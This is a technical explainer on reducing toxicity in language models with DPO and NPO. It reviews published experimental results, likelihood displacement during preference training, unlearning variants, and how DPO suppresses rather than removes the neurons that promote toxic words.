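Yang and colleagues used the same pairs to train GPT-2 medium and three newer base models. The table gives mean toxicity scores on the 1,199 challenge prompts and perplexity on WikiText-2. Yang and colleagues reported log perplexity, which is converted here to perplexity. Both papers date from 2024.

| Model | Scorer | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
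|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium (Lee) | Perspective | 0.453 | 0.208 | 21.7 | 23.3 |
| GPT-2 medium (Yang) | Detoxify | 0.545 | 0.210 | 21.8 | 23.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Detoxify | 0.496 | 0.241 | 7.0 | 14.7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Detoxify | 0.488 | 0.245 | 100 | 172 |
| Mistral-7B | Detoxify | 0.507 | 0.191 | 5.8 | 7.5 |

DPO cut the toxicity score by 50% to 62% in every case, a substantial effect on prompts chosen for being difficult. Pairs written by a small model from 2019 can therefore detoxify much larger models.

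The side effects varied more between models than the reduction in toxicity did. Llama's perplexity doubled, although its F1 score barely changed, from 0.225 to 0.221. Gemma's perplexity rose by 72%, but its starting value of 100 is strangely high for a model of its generation, so that measurement may be faulty.

One possible reason for the damage is that GPT-2 generated the preferred texts. Training raised the probability of these texts relative to the toxic ones, and although they resembled GPT-2's usual output, for Llama they were the writing of a weaker model. This can't be the full explanation, because Mistral's perplexity rose by only 28% even though its toxicity fell the most of the three newer models. The training settings may also have suited some models better than others. A developer adapting this recipe should probably generate new pairs with the model being detoxified and try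 several learning rates.

### Training in English and testing in 17 languages

Most preference data is in English, so it would help if English training also reduced toxicity in other languages. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) tested whether it does by training six multilingual or mostly English models on Lee and colleagues' English pairs.

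They then took prompts from RTP-LX, a set of about 1,000 toxic prompts that professionals either translated from RealToxicityPrompts or wrote for a particular language. For each prompt in 17 languages, including English, they sampled 25 continuations of 20 tokens and scored them with Perspective. The "at least one toxic" columns give the probability that at least one of a prompt's 25 continuations is toxic.

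| Model | Training | At least one toxic, before | At least one toxic, after | Mean toxicity before | Mean toxicity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT, 1.3B | Full | 46.8% | 3.9% | 0.121 | 0.028 |
| BLOOM, 1.7B | Full | 45.6% | 6.3% | 0.122 | 0.033 |
| BLOOM, 7.1B | QLoRA | 49.2% | 14.5% | 0.139 | 0.054 |
| Llama 2, 7B | QLoRA | 55.5% | 21.4% | 0.142 | 0.061 |
| Llama 3, 8B | QLoRA | 64.2% | 20.1% | 0.184 | 0.063 |
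| Aya-23, 8B | QLoRA | 56.8% | 23.2% | 0.150 | 0.062 |

After DPO training, mGPT rarely produced anything toxic, even in 25 attempts. The larger models improved less. The researchers trained these models with QLoRA, a version of LoRA that compresses the frozen weights to save memory, and updated less than 2% of the parameters. They think this training method, rather than model size, is the main reason for the weaker effect.

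The fluency results fit that explanation. The perplexity of the continuations, measured with a separate multilingual model, rose by 26% for mGPT and 37% for the small BLOOM, but by only 13% to 23% for the four larger models, which seem to have changed less overall. Higher learning rates reduced toxicity further but made the text less fluent, so developers can trade some fluency for lower toxicity.

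The larger models' output became more repetitive in some cases. For Aya-23, the share of distinct two-word sequences in the continuations fell from 0.78 to 0.66. The researchers also gave the 7.1-billion-parameter BLOOM three multiple-choice tests in four languages and found almost no change in its scores. This is weak evidence that the model kept its abilities, because it scored only 27% to 29% on one of the tests, MMLU, before training, and random guessing gives 25%.

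Less toxic continuations could still be disturbing. One Spanish prompt contained a death threat against gay people. Before training, mGPT continued it with an insult, and afterwards with what looked like a news report in which an official confirmed the deaths of the young people.

The benefit also differed between languages. In mGPT, it was largest for Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch, and smallest for Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which made up less of its pretraining data. English training can transfer to other languages because mGPT uses many of the same neurons for toxic text in different languages, so a language it represents very differently from English should benefit less.

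Li, Yong and Bach propose a way to predict how much toxicity will fall in each language. They took 200 toxic prompts in several languages and tested how often they could match a prompt to its English version using only mGPT's hidden states. Toxicity fell more in languages where the matching was more accurate, with a correlation of 0.73. The test requires translated prompts but no toxicity classifier in the new language, so a developer could use it to decide which languages need their own training pairs.

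Perspective covers only languages with moderate or large amounts of text, so this study can't show whether English training protects speakers of languages with little text. The result may not apply to other kinds of safety training. Earlier studies found that training a model in English to refuse malicious instructions transfers poorly to other languages, and Dong and colleagues found similarly uneven transfer with knowledge editing.

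### Models that write their own pairs

Several researchers have tried to make better pairs by generating them with the model they are detoxifying. Kim and Lee (2024) did this for dialogue models, using a control token to make the model write unsafe responses and then training it to reject them.

In self-reflective detoxification, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the model also finds and rewrites its own toxic text. The method keeps the standard DPO loss and changes only the data. The model first responds to a set of prompts and marks expressions in its responses as toxic. The most frequent ones form a signal list. Zhang and colleagues tried lists of 5 to 100 entries and found that 50 gave the best balance between detoxification and the amount of computation.

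The model then generates text for a new set of prompts, and software checks each new word against the list. When a word matches, the model classifies whether the sentence is actually toxic. If it is, the model rewrites the sentence and continues from the new version. The original sentence and the rewrite form a preference pair, with the rewrite as the preferred text. At most 0.02% of the rewrites scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

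The researchers trained four instruction-tuned models on pairs from 20,000 prompts in ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about social groups that are often prejudiced without being crude. They tested the models on 4,000 other ToxiGen prompts and compared the results with those from DPO training on ParaDetox and on DetoxLLM, a dataset written by ChatGPT. The table shows the percentage of continuations that scored above 0.5 on Perspective.

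| Model | Untrained | ParaDetox | DetoxLLM | Own pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 39.5 | 27.8 | 25.3 | 20.0 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 38.3 | 30.1 | 28.0 | 21.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 33.7 | 16.3 | 17.2 | 8.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 37.1 | 33.6 | 30.7 | 13.7 |

The models' own pairs worked best every time, but the comparison is not quite fair because those pairs came from the same collection as the test prompts and the other two datasets did not. In a better-matched test on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the researchers gave the same 6,000 prompts to an older method, CMD, which finds toxic phrases with a separate network and has another language model rewrite them. Training on CMD's pairs reduced toxic output from 26.8% to 14.4%, and training on the model's own pairs reduced it to 11.4%, a much smaller advantage than in the first comparison.

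Each of the four models still wrote at least one continuation that scored above 0.90. MMLU scores did not fall for any model, but perplexity more than doubled for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (from 1.9 to 4.4) and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (from 2.1 to 4.8).

The method's main advantage is that it needs no human labels or outside classifier during training, but it only works if the model is already good at recognising toxicity. When asked to classify ToxiGen statements, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones as toxic, while the base version flagged 53%. For a base model, a developer would need an outside judge or a method like PPLM.

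None of the DPO studies above tested a model with more than 8 billion parameters, and the newest models in them date from 2024. The results were consistent across model families, so DPO would plausibly reduce toxicity in larger models too, but the size of the reduction and any loss of fluency are unknown.

### When the preferred text also becomes less likely

DPO's loss depends on the difference between two changes in log-probability, so it can fall even when both texts become less likely. In the worked example, the log-probability of the preferred text rose by 2 and that of the toxic text fell by 10. If the preferred text's had fallen by 5, from −40 to −45, and the toxic text's by 17, from −35 to −52, the difference would still be 12 and the loss 0.263, but the preferred text would be 148 times less likely than before training.

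In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) define likelihood displacement as a drop in the average log-probability of the preferred texts from before training to after, even though the loss has fallen. Since probabilities must sum to one, some other text becomes more likely. The displacement is benign if that text is as good as the preferred one and catastrophic if it is much worse.

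They demonstrated both kinds by training each model with DPO on a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred and rejected answers were one token each. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" dropped from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but mostly because variants such as "yes" replaced it. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" dropped from 0.85 to 0.01 and "Yes" became much more likely.

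Training can produce the opposite answer, as in this invented example. A model scores each token by multiplying the hidden state by that token's list of numbers and adding up the results. Suppose the lists are (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". If the hidden state is (−2, −5), the scores are 2, −1 and −2, and "No" has a probability of 94%.

To favour "No" over "Never", DPO moves the hidden state along the difference between their lists, (1, −1). Each step in that direction changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1. After two steps the scores are 0, −7 and 0. The gap between "No" and "Never" has grown from 3 to 7, so the loss has fallen as intended, but "No" and "Yes" are now equally likely, at about 50% each. "No" and "Never" both have a negative first number, so moving the hidden state away from "Never" also lowers the score of "No".

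The same thing can happen with full responses. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with DPO to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because the training moved probability from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

Their analysis suggests that displacement is worst when the model represents the two texts in a pair similarly. They measure this with the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES, score. If $h_+$ is the sum of the hidden states from which the model predicts each token of the preferred text, and $h_-$ is the same sum for the rejected text, then

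$$\mathrm{CHES}=h_+\cdot h_- - \|h_+\|^2.$$

For example, if $h_+$ is (3, 1) and $h_-$ is (4, 2), the score is 14 − 10 = 4. If $h_-$ is (−1, 2) instead, the score is −1 − 10 = −11. The pair with the higher score is more likely to cause displacement. Removing high-scoring pairs prevented the drop in refusals and worked better than adding a loss term that directly rewards the preferred text.

*Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) proves that a small training step raises a response's probability if the response wins its comparisons more often than the current model's implied rate, and lowers it if the response wins less often. A text that wins 90% of its comparisons can therefore lose probability once the implied rate reaches 95%. This seems less relevant to Lee and colleagues' data, where the non-toxic text always wins. Similarity between the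 two texts is a more likely cause of any loss in its probability there.

Lee and colleagues report toxicity, perplexity and F1, but not the log-probability of the preferred texts, so it is unclear whether displacement occurred in their model. Perplexity rose only slightly, which suggests that any displacement did little harm to the model's predictions of ordinary text. ParaDetox seems riskier because its rewrites stay so close to the originals, although Zhang and colleagues measured similarity in meaning rather than CHES. Razin and colleagues found that other similarity measures were poor at identifying the pairs that cause displacement. A developer should compute CHES scores for their own model and pairs before removing any.

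### Checking for displacement during training

The loss alone can't reveal displacement, but common training software records enough to detect it. Hugging Face's TRL library, which Li, Yong and Bach used, logs the change in each text's log-probability relative to the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$. It calls these values rewards. Here they are for the two versions of the worked example:

| Logged value | Preferred text rises | Preferred text falls |
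|---|---|---|
| Reward of preferred text | +0.2 | −0.5 |
| Reward of rejected text | −1.0 | −1.7 |
| Margin | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Loss | 0.263 | 0.263 |

A negative average reward for the preferred texts means that displacement has occurred. A positive average can hide displacement, because large gains on a few pairs can outweigh losses on many others. It therefore helps to log the share of pairs whose preferred text has become less likely.

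The developer should record the same values for held-out pairs. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found that the log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell sharply on test data too, so the problem isn't limited to the training examples.

A negative value is a reason to investigate the model but not necessarily to discard it, since the probability may have gone to other harmless continuations. The logs don't record where it went, so the developer has to generate continuations for some of the training prompts and read them. If they are polite and coherent, the displacement is probably benign. If they are repetitive or hostile, the developer can go back to an earlier checkpoint, remove the pairs with the highest CHES scores, and train again.

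## Training against toxic text alone with NPO

DPO needs a polite counterpart for every toxic text, and developers often have only the toxic texts. A forum's moderators, for example, may have thousands of deleted posts but no civil versions of them. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) trains the model to assign lower probability to the toxic posts without needing pairs.

*Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced NPO for unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training examples without retraining the model from scratch. Unlearning researchers call these examples the forget text. The retain text is the examples on which the model's behaviour should stay the same. In detoxification, the forget text is toxic and the retain text is harmless.

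### Why gradient ascent wrecks a model

The simplest way to train against toxic text is to run ordinary training in reverse. Ordinary training raises the log-probability of its text, and gradient ascent lowers it. For a toxic text $y$ after a prompt $x$, the loss to minimise is

$$L_{\text{GA}}=\log\pi_\theta(y|x).$$

This loss has no minimum. Lowering a text's log-probability from −35 to −45 reduces the loss by 10, and so does lowering it from −1,035 to −1,045, although the second change makes no practical difference.

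Gradient ascent also pushes harder on a token as the token becomes less likely. If a token has probability $p$, the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the token's score is $1-p$. That is 0.5 for a token with a probability of 50%, and 0.999 for a token with a probability of 0.1%. In unlikelihood training, the 2019 method, the corresponding push is $p$, which shrinks as the token becomes less likely.

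The weights that produce insults also produce ordinary text, so changing them without limit through gradient ascent damages the model's other output too. Zhang, Lin and colleagues call the result catastrophic collapse. In their tests, gradient ascent quickly reduced a model's general ability to zero and left it writing gibberish. Stopping early can prevent this, but the right moment varied between tasks with no clear pattern. On the smallest task, the best result came after six updates.

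The toxicity score alone won't reveal this collapse, because gibberish counts as clean.

### Dropping the preferred text from DPO

The DPO loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$, where the margin $m$ compares the change in the preferred text's log-probability with the change in the toxic text's. Write $r$ for the change in the toxic text's log-probability, $\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$. Without a preferred text, only the second half of the margin is left:

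$$m=-\beta r.$$

This is the margin DPO would give if the preferred text's probability never changed. NPO also multiplies the loss by $2/\beta$, which gives

$$L_{\text{NPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta r)=\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+e^{\beta r}\right).$$

Training minimises the average of this over the forget text. Unlike the gradient ascent loss, it can't fall below zero. Its gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{NPO}}=w\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y|x),\qquad w=\frac{2e^{\beta r}}{1+e^{\beta r}}.$$

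NPO is gradient ascent with each text's gradient multiplied by an adaptive weight $w$. The weight is 1 at the start of training, when the model being trained is identical to the reference model, and approaches zero as the text becomes much less likely under the trained model than under the reference model.

The number $\beta$ controls how soon the weight fades. When $\beta$ is small, $\log(1+e^{\beta r})$ is close to $\log 2+\beta r/2$, so

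$$L_{\text{NPO}}\approx\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+r.$$

The first term is constant, and $r$ differs from $\log\pi_\theta$ only by the reference model's log-probability, which is also constant. NPO therefore becomes gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero, with a weight of 1 however far the text's probability has fallen.

### What the fading weight protects

In the DPO example, the log-probability of the toxic text falls by 10, from −35 to −45. With $\beta=0.1$, the term $e^{\beta r}$ is $e^{-1}$, or 0.368. The NPO loss falls from 20 × log 2 = 13.86 to 20 × log 1.368 = 6.27, and the weight falls from 1 to 2 × 0.368 / 1.368 = 0.54. The table continues the example and shows the weight for two other values of $\beta$.

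| Fall in log-probability | Loss, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.1 | Weight, β = 0.01 | Weight, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13.86 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 6.27 | 0.54 | 0.95 | 0.013 |
| 20 | 2.54 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.0001 |
| 50 | 0.13 | 0.013 | 0.76 | below 0.0001 |

The fading weight limits unnecessary updates to the rest of the model. Once a text has become much less likely, it has little further influence on training, which then concentrates on the texts whose likelihood has changed least.

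Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model, the distance from the original model grows in proportion to the number of updates under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Ignoring constants, going from 100 to 10,000 updates makes the distance 100 times larger with gradient ascent and twice as large with NPO. So even in this setting, NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it. The proof assumes that the forget examples have little in common, which is unlikely to be true of insults, so it's only suggestive for language models.

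The weight also does not determine what the model writes instead. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that NPO specifies what to avoid but gives no preferred alternative. The probability taken from one insult could go to a polite reply, nonsense or a different insult.

NPO can make a toxic text less likely without making every part of it less likely. Its loss depends only on the text's total log-probability, so a fall of 10 could come entirely from the last word of a 20-word threat, leaving the model just as likely to write the first 19.

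### Adding harmless text

The NPO loss doesn't include any harmless text, so developers usually add a second term:

$$L=L_{\text{NPO}}+\lambda L_{\text{retain}},\qquad L_{\text{retain}}=-\log\pi_\theta(y_r|x_r).$$

The retain loss is the ordinary training loss, averaged over retain texts $y_r$ with prompts $x_r$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In practice, NPO therefore needs harmless text as well as toxic text, but the two do not need to be paired.

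Leaving out the retain loss can severely damage the model. In *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten*, Zhou, Zytko and colleagues (2025) tested NPO on MUSE, a benchmark that requires a model to forget either news articles or the Harry Potter books. They measured how much knowledge the model kept by comparing its answers about the retain text with the correct ones.

| Knowledge of retain text | News | Books |
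|---|---|---|
| Original model | 54.6 | 69.4 |
| Gradient ascent alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO alone | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| NPO with retain loss | 42.4 | 10.6 |

In MUSE, NPO alone did as much damage to the model as gradient ascent. The forget sets are large, so training probably ran long enough for even NPO's slower drift to ruin the model. Adding the retain loss helped a lot with the news articles but much less with the books.

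The best value of $\lambda$, the weight on the retain loss, depends on the task. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues varied it from 0 to 5, the model's general ability improved throughout. Forgetting also improved until $\lambda$ reached about 2, then got worse. They suggest that the retain loss preserves sentence structure while NPO removes specific facts, and that too large a $\lambda$ makes the retain loss outweigh the NPO term.

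The choice of retain text probably matters too. Polite posts from the same forum would do more than Wikipedia articles to keep the model writing about the forum's usual topics.

### The original tests on forgetting facts

The 2024 experiments that established NPO used TOFU, a benchmark with 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, and didn't involve toxicity. Zhang, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat on all 200 authors, then tried to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of them.

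Ideally, the model behaves as if it had never seen those authors. The researchers therefore trained a comparison model on only the remaining authors and tested statistically for differences between the two. They counted a p-value above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting, which is a fairly lenient standard because such a value only means that the test failed to detect a difference.

When forgetting 5% of the authors, only versions of NPO passed. At 10%, NPO with a retain loss was the only method that passed while largely preserving the model's general ability. It also passed at 50% with the retain weight raised to 5, and at 90% with the weight raised to 12.

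These results show that NPO is more stable than gradient ascent, but they give little evidence of how well it detoxifies. A model succeeds on TOFU by giving fluent but wrong answers about the authors it was meant to forget, and toxicity has no equivalent of a wrong answer. Toxicity is also a broad tendency learned from huge amounts of text, while forgetting 10% of TOFU involves only 400 question-and-answer pairs. It would usually be too expensive to pretrain a comparison model on a corpus without toxic text.

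### Later variants

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) criticises NPO's reliance on the reference model. At the start of training, NPO gives every text a weight of about 1, so it behaves like gradient ascent just when the model is changing fastest. The weight also depends only on how far a text's probability has fallen, not on how likely the text was to begin with.

Fan and colleagues found that NPO was worse at making the model forget short answers than long ones (p-values of 0.58 and 0.81, respectively), and failed almost completely on answers the model had strongly memorised. This could matter for toxicity, because many insults are short stock phrases.

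Their variant, SimNPO, removes the reference model and divides the log-probability by the number of tokens, $|y|$:

$$L_{\text{SimNPO}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma\left(-\frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y|x)-\gamma\right).$$

The margin $\gamma$ is usually zero, in which case the gradient weight is

$$w'=\frac{2\,\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}{1+\pi_\theta(y|x)^{\beta/|y|}}\cdot\frac{1}{|y|}.$$

Suppose $\beta=1$, and compare a three-token insult with a log-probability of −4.6 to a 20-token rant with a log-probability of −35. NPO initially gives both a weight of 1. SimNPO gives the insult a weight of 0.118, eight times the rant's 0.015. This partly offsets the rant's advantage of having a gradient summed over 20 tokens.

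When both methods were used with a retain loss to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, SimNPO reached a p-value of 0.99, compared with 0.79 for NPO. SimNPO's general ability score was only slightly higher, at 0.58 compared with 0.57 for NPO and 0.62 for the original model. NPO sometimes produced repeated text, while SimNPO's answers were closer to those of the comparison model.

SimNPO is still used, but papers use the name for different set-ups. *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?* (2026) describes it as having no explicit retain objective, although Fan and colleagues combine it with a retain objective. A developer comparing published results should check which version each paper used.

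NPO also lowers the probability of every word in a toxic text, including harmless ones such as "you" and "are". Token-selective variants address this. Zhou and colleagues first sort the words into unwanted and general ones, either by asking ChatGPT or by hiding each word and having DistilBERT, a small language model, guess it. If DistilBERT guesses correctly, they treat the word as general.

On TOFU, NPO reduced general ability from 0.76 to 0.11, and applying it only to the unwanted words still caused a 74% drop. The researchers therefore added a loss that keeps the general words likely and replaced NPO with a loss that directly lowers the scores of the unwanted words.

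The second change is needed because a word's probability can fall either when its own score drops or when another word's score rises. In the invented model from the first section, "idiot" has a score of 6 and "help" has 4. Lowering "idiot" to 1 or raising "help" to 9 would each reduce the probability of "idiot" to 5%. Both reduce the NPO loss by the same amount, but raising "help" could make the model produce that word where it doesn't belong.

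With a retain loss, the full method scored 40.2 for knowledge of the retain text on MUSE Books, far above NPO's 10.6 but below SimNPO's 52.7. Its weakness in detoxification is that DistilBERT might easily guess the swear word in a stock phrase, and the method would then preserve it. Some abuse, such as "people like you shouldn't exist", also contains no toxic words.

### NPO's record on toxicity

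Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) compared NPO with DPO on toxicity. They trained models with each method on Lee and colleagues' pairs, using the non-toxic continuations as NPO's retain text. The table gives Perspective's mean toxicity scores before any further training.

| Model | Test | Untrained | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.513 | 0.230 | 0.224 |
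| GPT-2 medium | Paired test set | 0.281 | 0.143 | 0.144 |
| Gemma-2B | RealToxicityPrompts | 0.486 | 0.439 | 0.244 |
| Gemma-2B | Paired test set | 0.208 | 0.247 | 0.146 |

On GPT-2 medium, NPO and DPO performed practically the same. On GPT-2 small, NPO reduced toxicity on the paired test set from 0.282 to 0.139, compared with 0.151 for DPO.

On Gemma-2B, NPO reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts by only 10%, while DPO halved it. On the paired test set, which resembles the training data, NPO made the model 19% more toxic. The model's MMLU score did not fall, but that would also be true of a model that had barely changed.

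Other work offers only indirect evidence. *SOUL* (2024), which includes NPO among its unlearning methods, used just 200 toxic examples as forget text and ordinary web text as retain text in its detoxification task. Another of its methods, PO, trains the model to answer toxic prompts with stock replies such as "I'd prefer to discuss something more constructive."

A later paper, *On Large Language Model Continual Unlearning* (2024), compared its detoxification method only with PO and a variant of PO, on the grounds that the earlier work had shown these to be the best baselines. If that ranking holds for toxicity, giving the model something to write instead of toxic text helps.

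### A weak objective or a badly tuned run

The published settings suggest that poor tuning explains much of the Gemma-2B result:

| Setting | GPT-2 medium, NPO | GPT-2 medium, DPO | Gemma-2B, NPO | Gemma-2B, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights trained | All | All | LoRA | LoRA |
| Learning rate | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000005 | 0.00001 |
| β | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

On GPT-2 medium, both methods used the same learning rate and $\beta$ and performed almost identically. On Gemma-2B, NPO used half of DPO's learning rate and a $\beta$ that makes its push fade much sooner. If the toxic text's log-probability fell by 10, NPO's weight would be 0.013. DPO's push would still be at 24% of its starting value if the preferred text's log-probability hadn't changed.

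NPO's learning rate was also low for LoRA. *SOUL* used 0.0001, twenty times as high, to fine-tune Llama-2-7B with LoRA for a different task. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues used 0.00005 for their own method on Gemma-2B.

They state that they used the standard DPO and NPO settings from the original papers and matched the reported performance. But NPO's original paper tested whether models forget facts, so matching its results wouldn't show that the settings suit detoxification. They weighted the toxic text more heavily relative to the retain text on Gemma-2B (0.8) than on GPT-2 medium (0.4), which should have made detoxification stronger.

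Too little training can't explain why toxicity rose on the paired test set, because an undertrained model should have stayed near 0.208. NPO may have moved probability from the toxic training texts to other toxic texts, which would be a weakness of the objective. The retain text is another possible cause, since it was generated by GPT-2, the more toxic model on this test.

Poor tuning seems the more likely explanation for the small improvement on RealToxicityPrompts, but the increase on the paired test set remains unexplained. Results from one model don't show that NPO fails on newer models, or that better settings would fix the problem.

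A developer who gets a similar result can diagnose it by measuring the log-probability of held-out toxic texts before and after training. If the log-probability has barely changed, the run was too weak and needs a higher learning rate or a smaller $\beta$. If it has fallen a lot but the model's continuations are still toxic, the probability has shifted to other abusive text, and more training on the same examples is unlikely to help.

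### Choosing between DPO and NPO

| | DPO | NPO |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A toxic and a non-toxic continuation of each prompt | Toxic text, plus unpaired harmless text |
| Stability | Preferred text can become less likely along with toxic text | Model can collapse without a retain loss |
| Side effects | Model may copy the style of the preferred texts | Repetition, lost knowledge, avoidance of topics common in the toxic text |
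| Signs of failure | Negative average reward for preferred texts, rising perplexity | Rising retain loss, broken text, new kinds of abuse |

DPO is the safer choice for a developer who has good pairs, because it has reduced toxicity in many more models. But the quality of the preferred texts matters. When Zhang, Lin and colleagues used DPO on TOFU with "I don't know" as the preferred answer, the model also began giving that answer to common-sense questions. A model detoxified using stock refusals could similarly start refusing harmless prompts.

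A developer without preference pairs can still use DPO by generating pairs with PPLM or by having a capable model rewrite its own toxic text. NPO is more useful when the available toxic text contains abuse that these methods don't reproduce well, such as the coded insults of a particular forum. In that case it makes sense to start with $\beta=0.1$ and a retain loss, try several learning rates, and read the continuations at each checkpoint.

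## What remains inside the model after training

A toxicity score measures a model's output, so it can't show whether training removed the ability to produce toxic text or only made the model use it less. Researchers have therefore compared models' weights and hidden states before and after detoxification. They agree that DPO leaves the parts that promote toxic words in place, but disagree about how it keeps those parts from dominating the output. It is also unclear how much it matters that these parts remain.

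### How a layer adds to the hidden state

Each layer of a language model has an attention component, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token's hidden state separately. Both add their output to the hidden state. Most research on toxicity inside models has focused on the MLP.

An MLP is made up of neurons. GPT-2 medium has 4,096 of them in each of its 24 layers, or 98,304 in total. Each neuron has a key vector and a value vector, two lists of numbers that are both as long as the hidden state. The neuron multiplies the hidden state by the key vector, number by number, and adds up the results to get their dot product. A fixed function $g$ converts the dot product into the neuron's activation, which determines how much of the value vector the neuron adds to the hidden state. For a hidden state $x$, the output of the whole MLP is

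$$\text{MLP}(x)=\sum_i m_i v_i,\qquad m_i=g(k_i\cdot x),$$

where $k_i$, $v_i$ and $m_i$ are the key vector, value vector and activation of neuron $i$. In GPT-2, $g$ is a function called GeLU. It hardly changes large positive numbers, and it turns negative numbers into very small negative ones, never below −0.17.

Here is an invented MLP with two neurons and a hidden state of (1, 2):

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
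|---|---|---|
| Key vector | (1, 0.5) | (1, −1) |
| Dot product with hidden state | 2 | −1 |
| Activation | 1.95 | −0.16 |
| Value vector | (0, 1) | (1, −1) |
| Added to hidden state | (0, 1.95) | (−0.16, 0.16) |

The two neurons together add (−0.16, 2.11), so the hidden state becomes (0.84, 4.11). If the model's vector for "idiot" is (0, 1), the word's score rises from 2 to 4.11, which makes it about eight times as likely relative to a word whose score stays the same.

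Nearly all of the increase comes from neuron 1. Neuron 2's value vector points away from "idiot", but its activation is negative, so it raises the score slightly.

### Finding the neurons that promote toxic words

Lee and colleagues used their toxicity probe, which classified 94% of held-out comments correctly, to search GPT-2 medium for neurons like neuron 1. The probe's weight vector is the same length as the hidden state, so they could compare it directly with each value vector.

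They used cosine similarity, which is the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for opposite ones. If the probe's weights are (1, 3), the similarity is 0.95 for neuron 1's value vector and −0.45 for neuron 2's.

The researchers kept the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe. To see which words a vector promotes, they calculated its dot product with each token's embedding and took the highest-scoring tokens. The model evidently has different vectors for different kinds of abuse. One in layer 19 promoted swear words along with "garbage" and "trash", one in layer 12 promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant", and one in layer 16 promoted "disgrace", "shameful" and "coward".

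A vector can resemble the probe without affecting what the model writes, so the researchers also subtracted some of these vectors from the final hidden state during generation. They chose the size of each subtraction so that perplexity would rise about as much as it did after DPO. Subtracting only the layer 19 vector reduced the mean toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305, and subtracting the probe's own weights reduced it to 0.245, which shows that these directions influence toxic output.

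### A few toxic neurons that DPO bypasses

Lee and colleagues then compared the weights before and after DPO. Every set of weights, including the toxic value vectors and their key vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version. The researchers suspect the weights changed so little because DPO penalises divergence from the reference model. The training settings probably contributed too, since about 1,500 updates at a learning rate of 0.000001 can't move any single weight very far.

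The toxic value vectors had barely changed, but their neurons had become less active. Lee and colleagues generated 20 tokens for each of the 1,199 challenge prompts and found lower average activations for the most toxic vectors. The key vectors had barely changed either, so the hidden states that reached these neurons had to be different. They had shifted in much the same direction for different prompts. The researchers call this shift an offset and argue that it moves the hidden state out of the region where toxic neurons activate.

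The offset comes from tiny changes in a very large number of neurons in earlier layers. Most of their value vectors changed in the opposite direction to the offset. However, most of these neurons were inactive on the toxic prompts, so GeLU gave them small negative activations, which reversed the direction of those changes.

Suppose 40,000 neurons in earlier layers each have an activation of −0.05, and training raises the second number of each neuron's value vector by 0.001. Each neuron then lowers the hidden state's second number by only 0.00005, but together they lower it by 2. In the two-neuron example, this moves the hidden state from (1, 2) to (1, 0), and neuron 1's activation drops from 1.95 to 0.84 although its own weights have not changed.

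The published version of the study also covers Llama-2-7B, where DPO lowered the toxicity score from 0.359 to 0.138. In this model each activation is the product of two terms, one of which acts as a gate that can shut the neuron off:

$$m_i=g(k_i\cdot x)\,(w_i\cdot x).$$

Here $w_i$ is a third list of weights. Both terms fell for the most toxic vectors, but the researchers did not find the opposing changes in earlier layers that they had seen in GPT-2. The toxic vectors remained in both models, but DPO suppressed them in different ways.

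A small change to the weights raised the detoxified GPT-2 medium's toxicity score from 0.208 to 0.458, slightly above its level before DPO, while comparable changes to Llama-2-7B restored less than half of the lost toxicity. DPO had therefore left GPT-2 medium fully capable of toxic output. But the experiment doesn't show how DPO reduced the toxicity, because the change that restored it may not have reversed what DPO did.

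### Testing how much the toxic neurons explain

Yang and colleagues, including Andrew Lee, who led the earlier study, tested whether lower activation of toxic neurons explains the effect of DPO. They trained new probes for GPT-2 medium, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, and selected the 256 neurons in each model whose value vectors were most similar to that model's probe.

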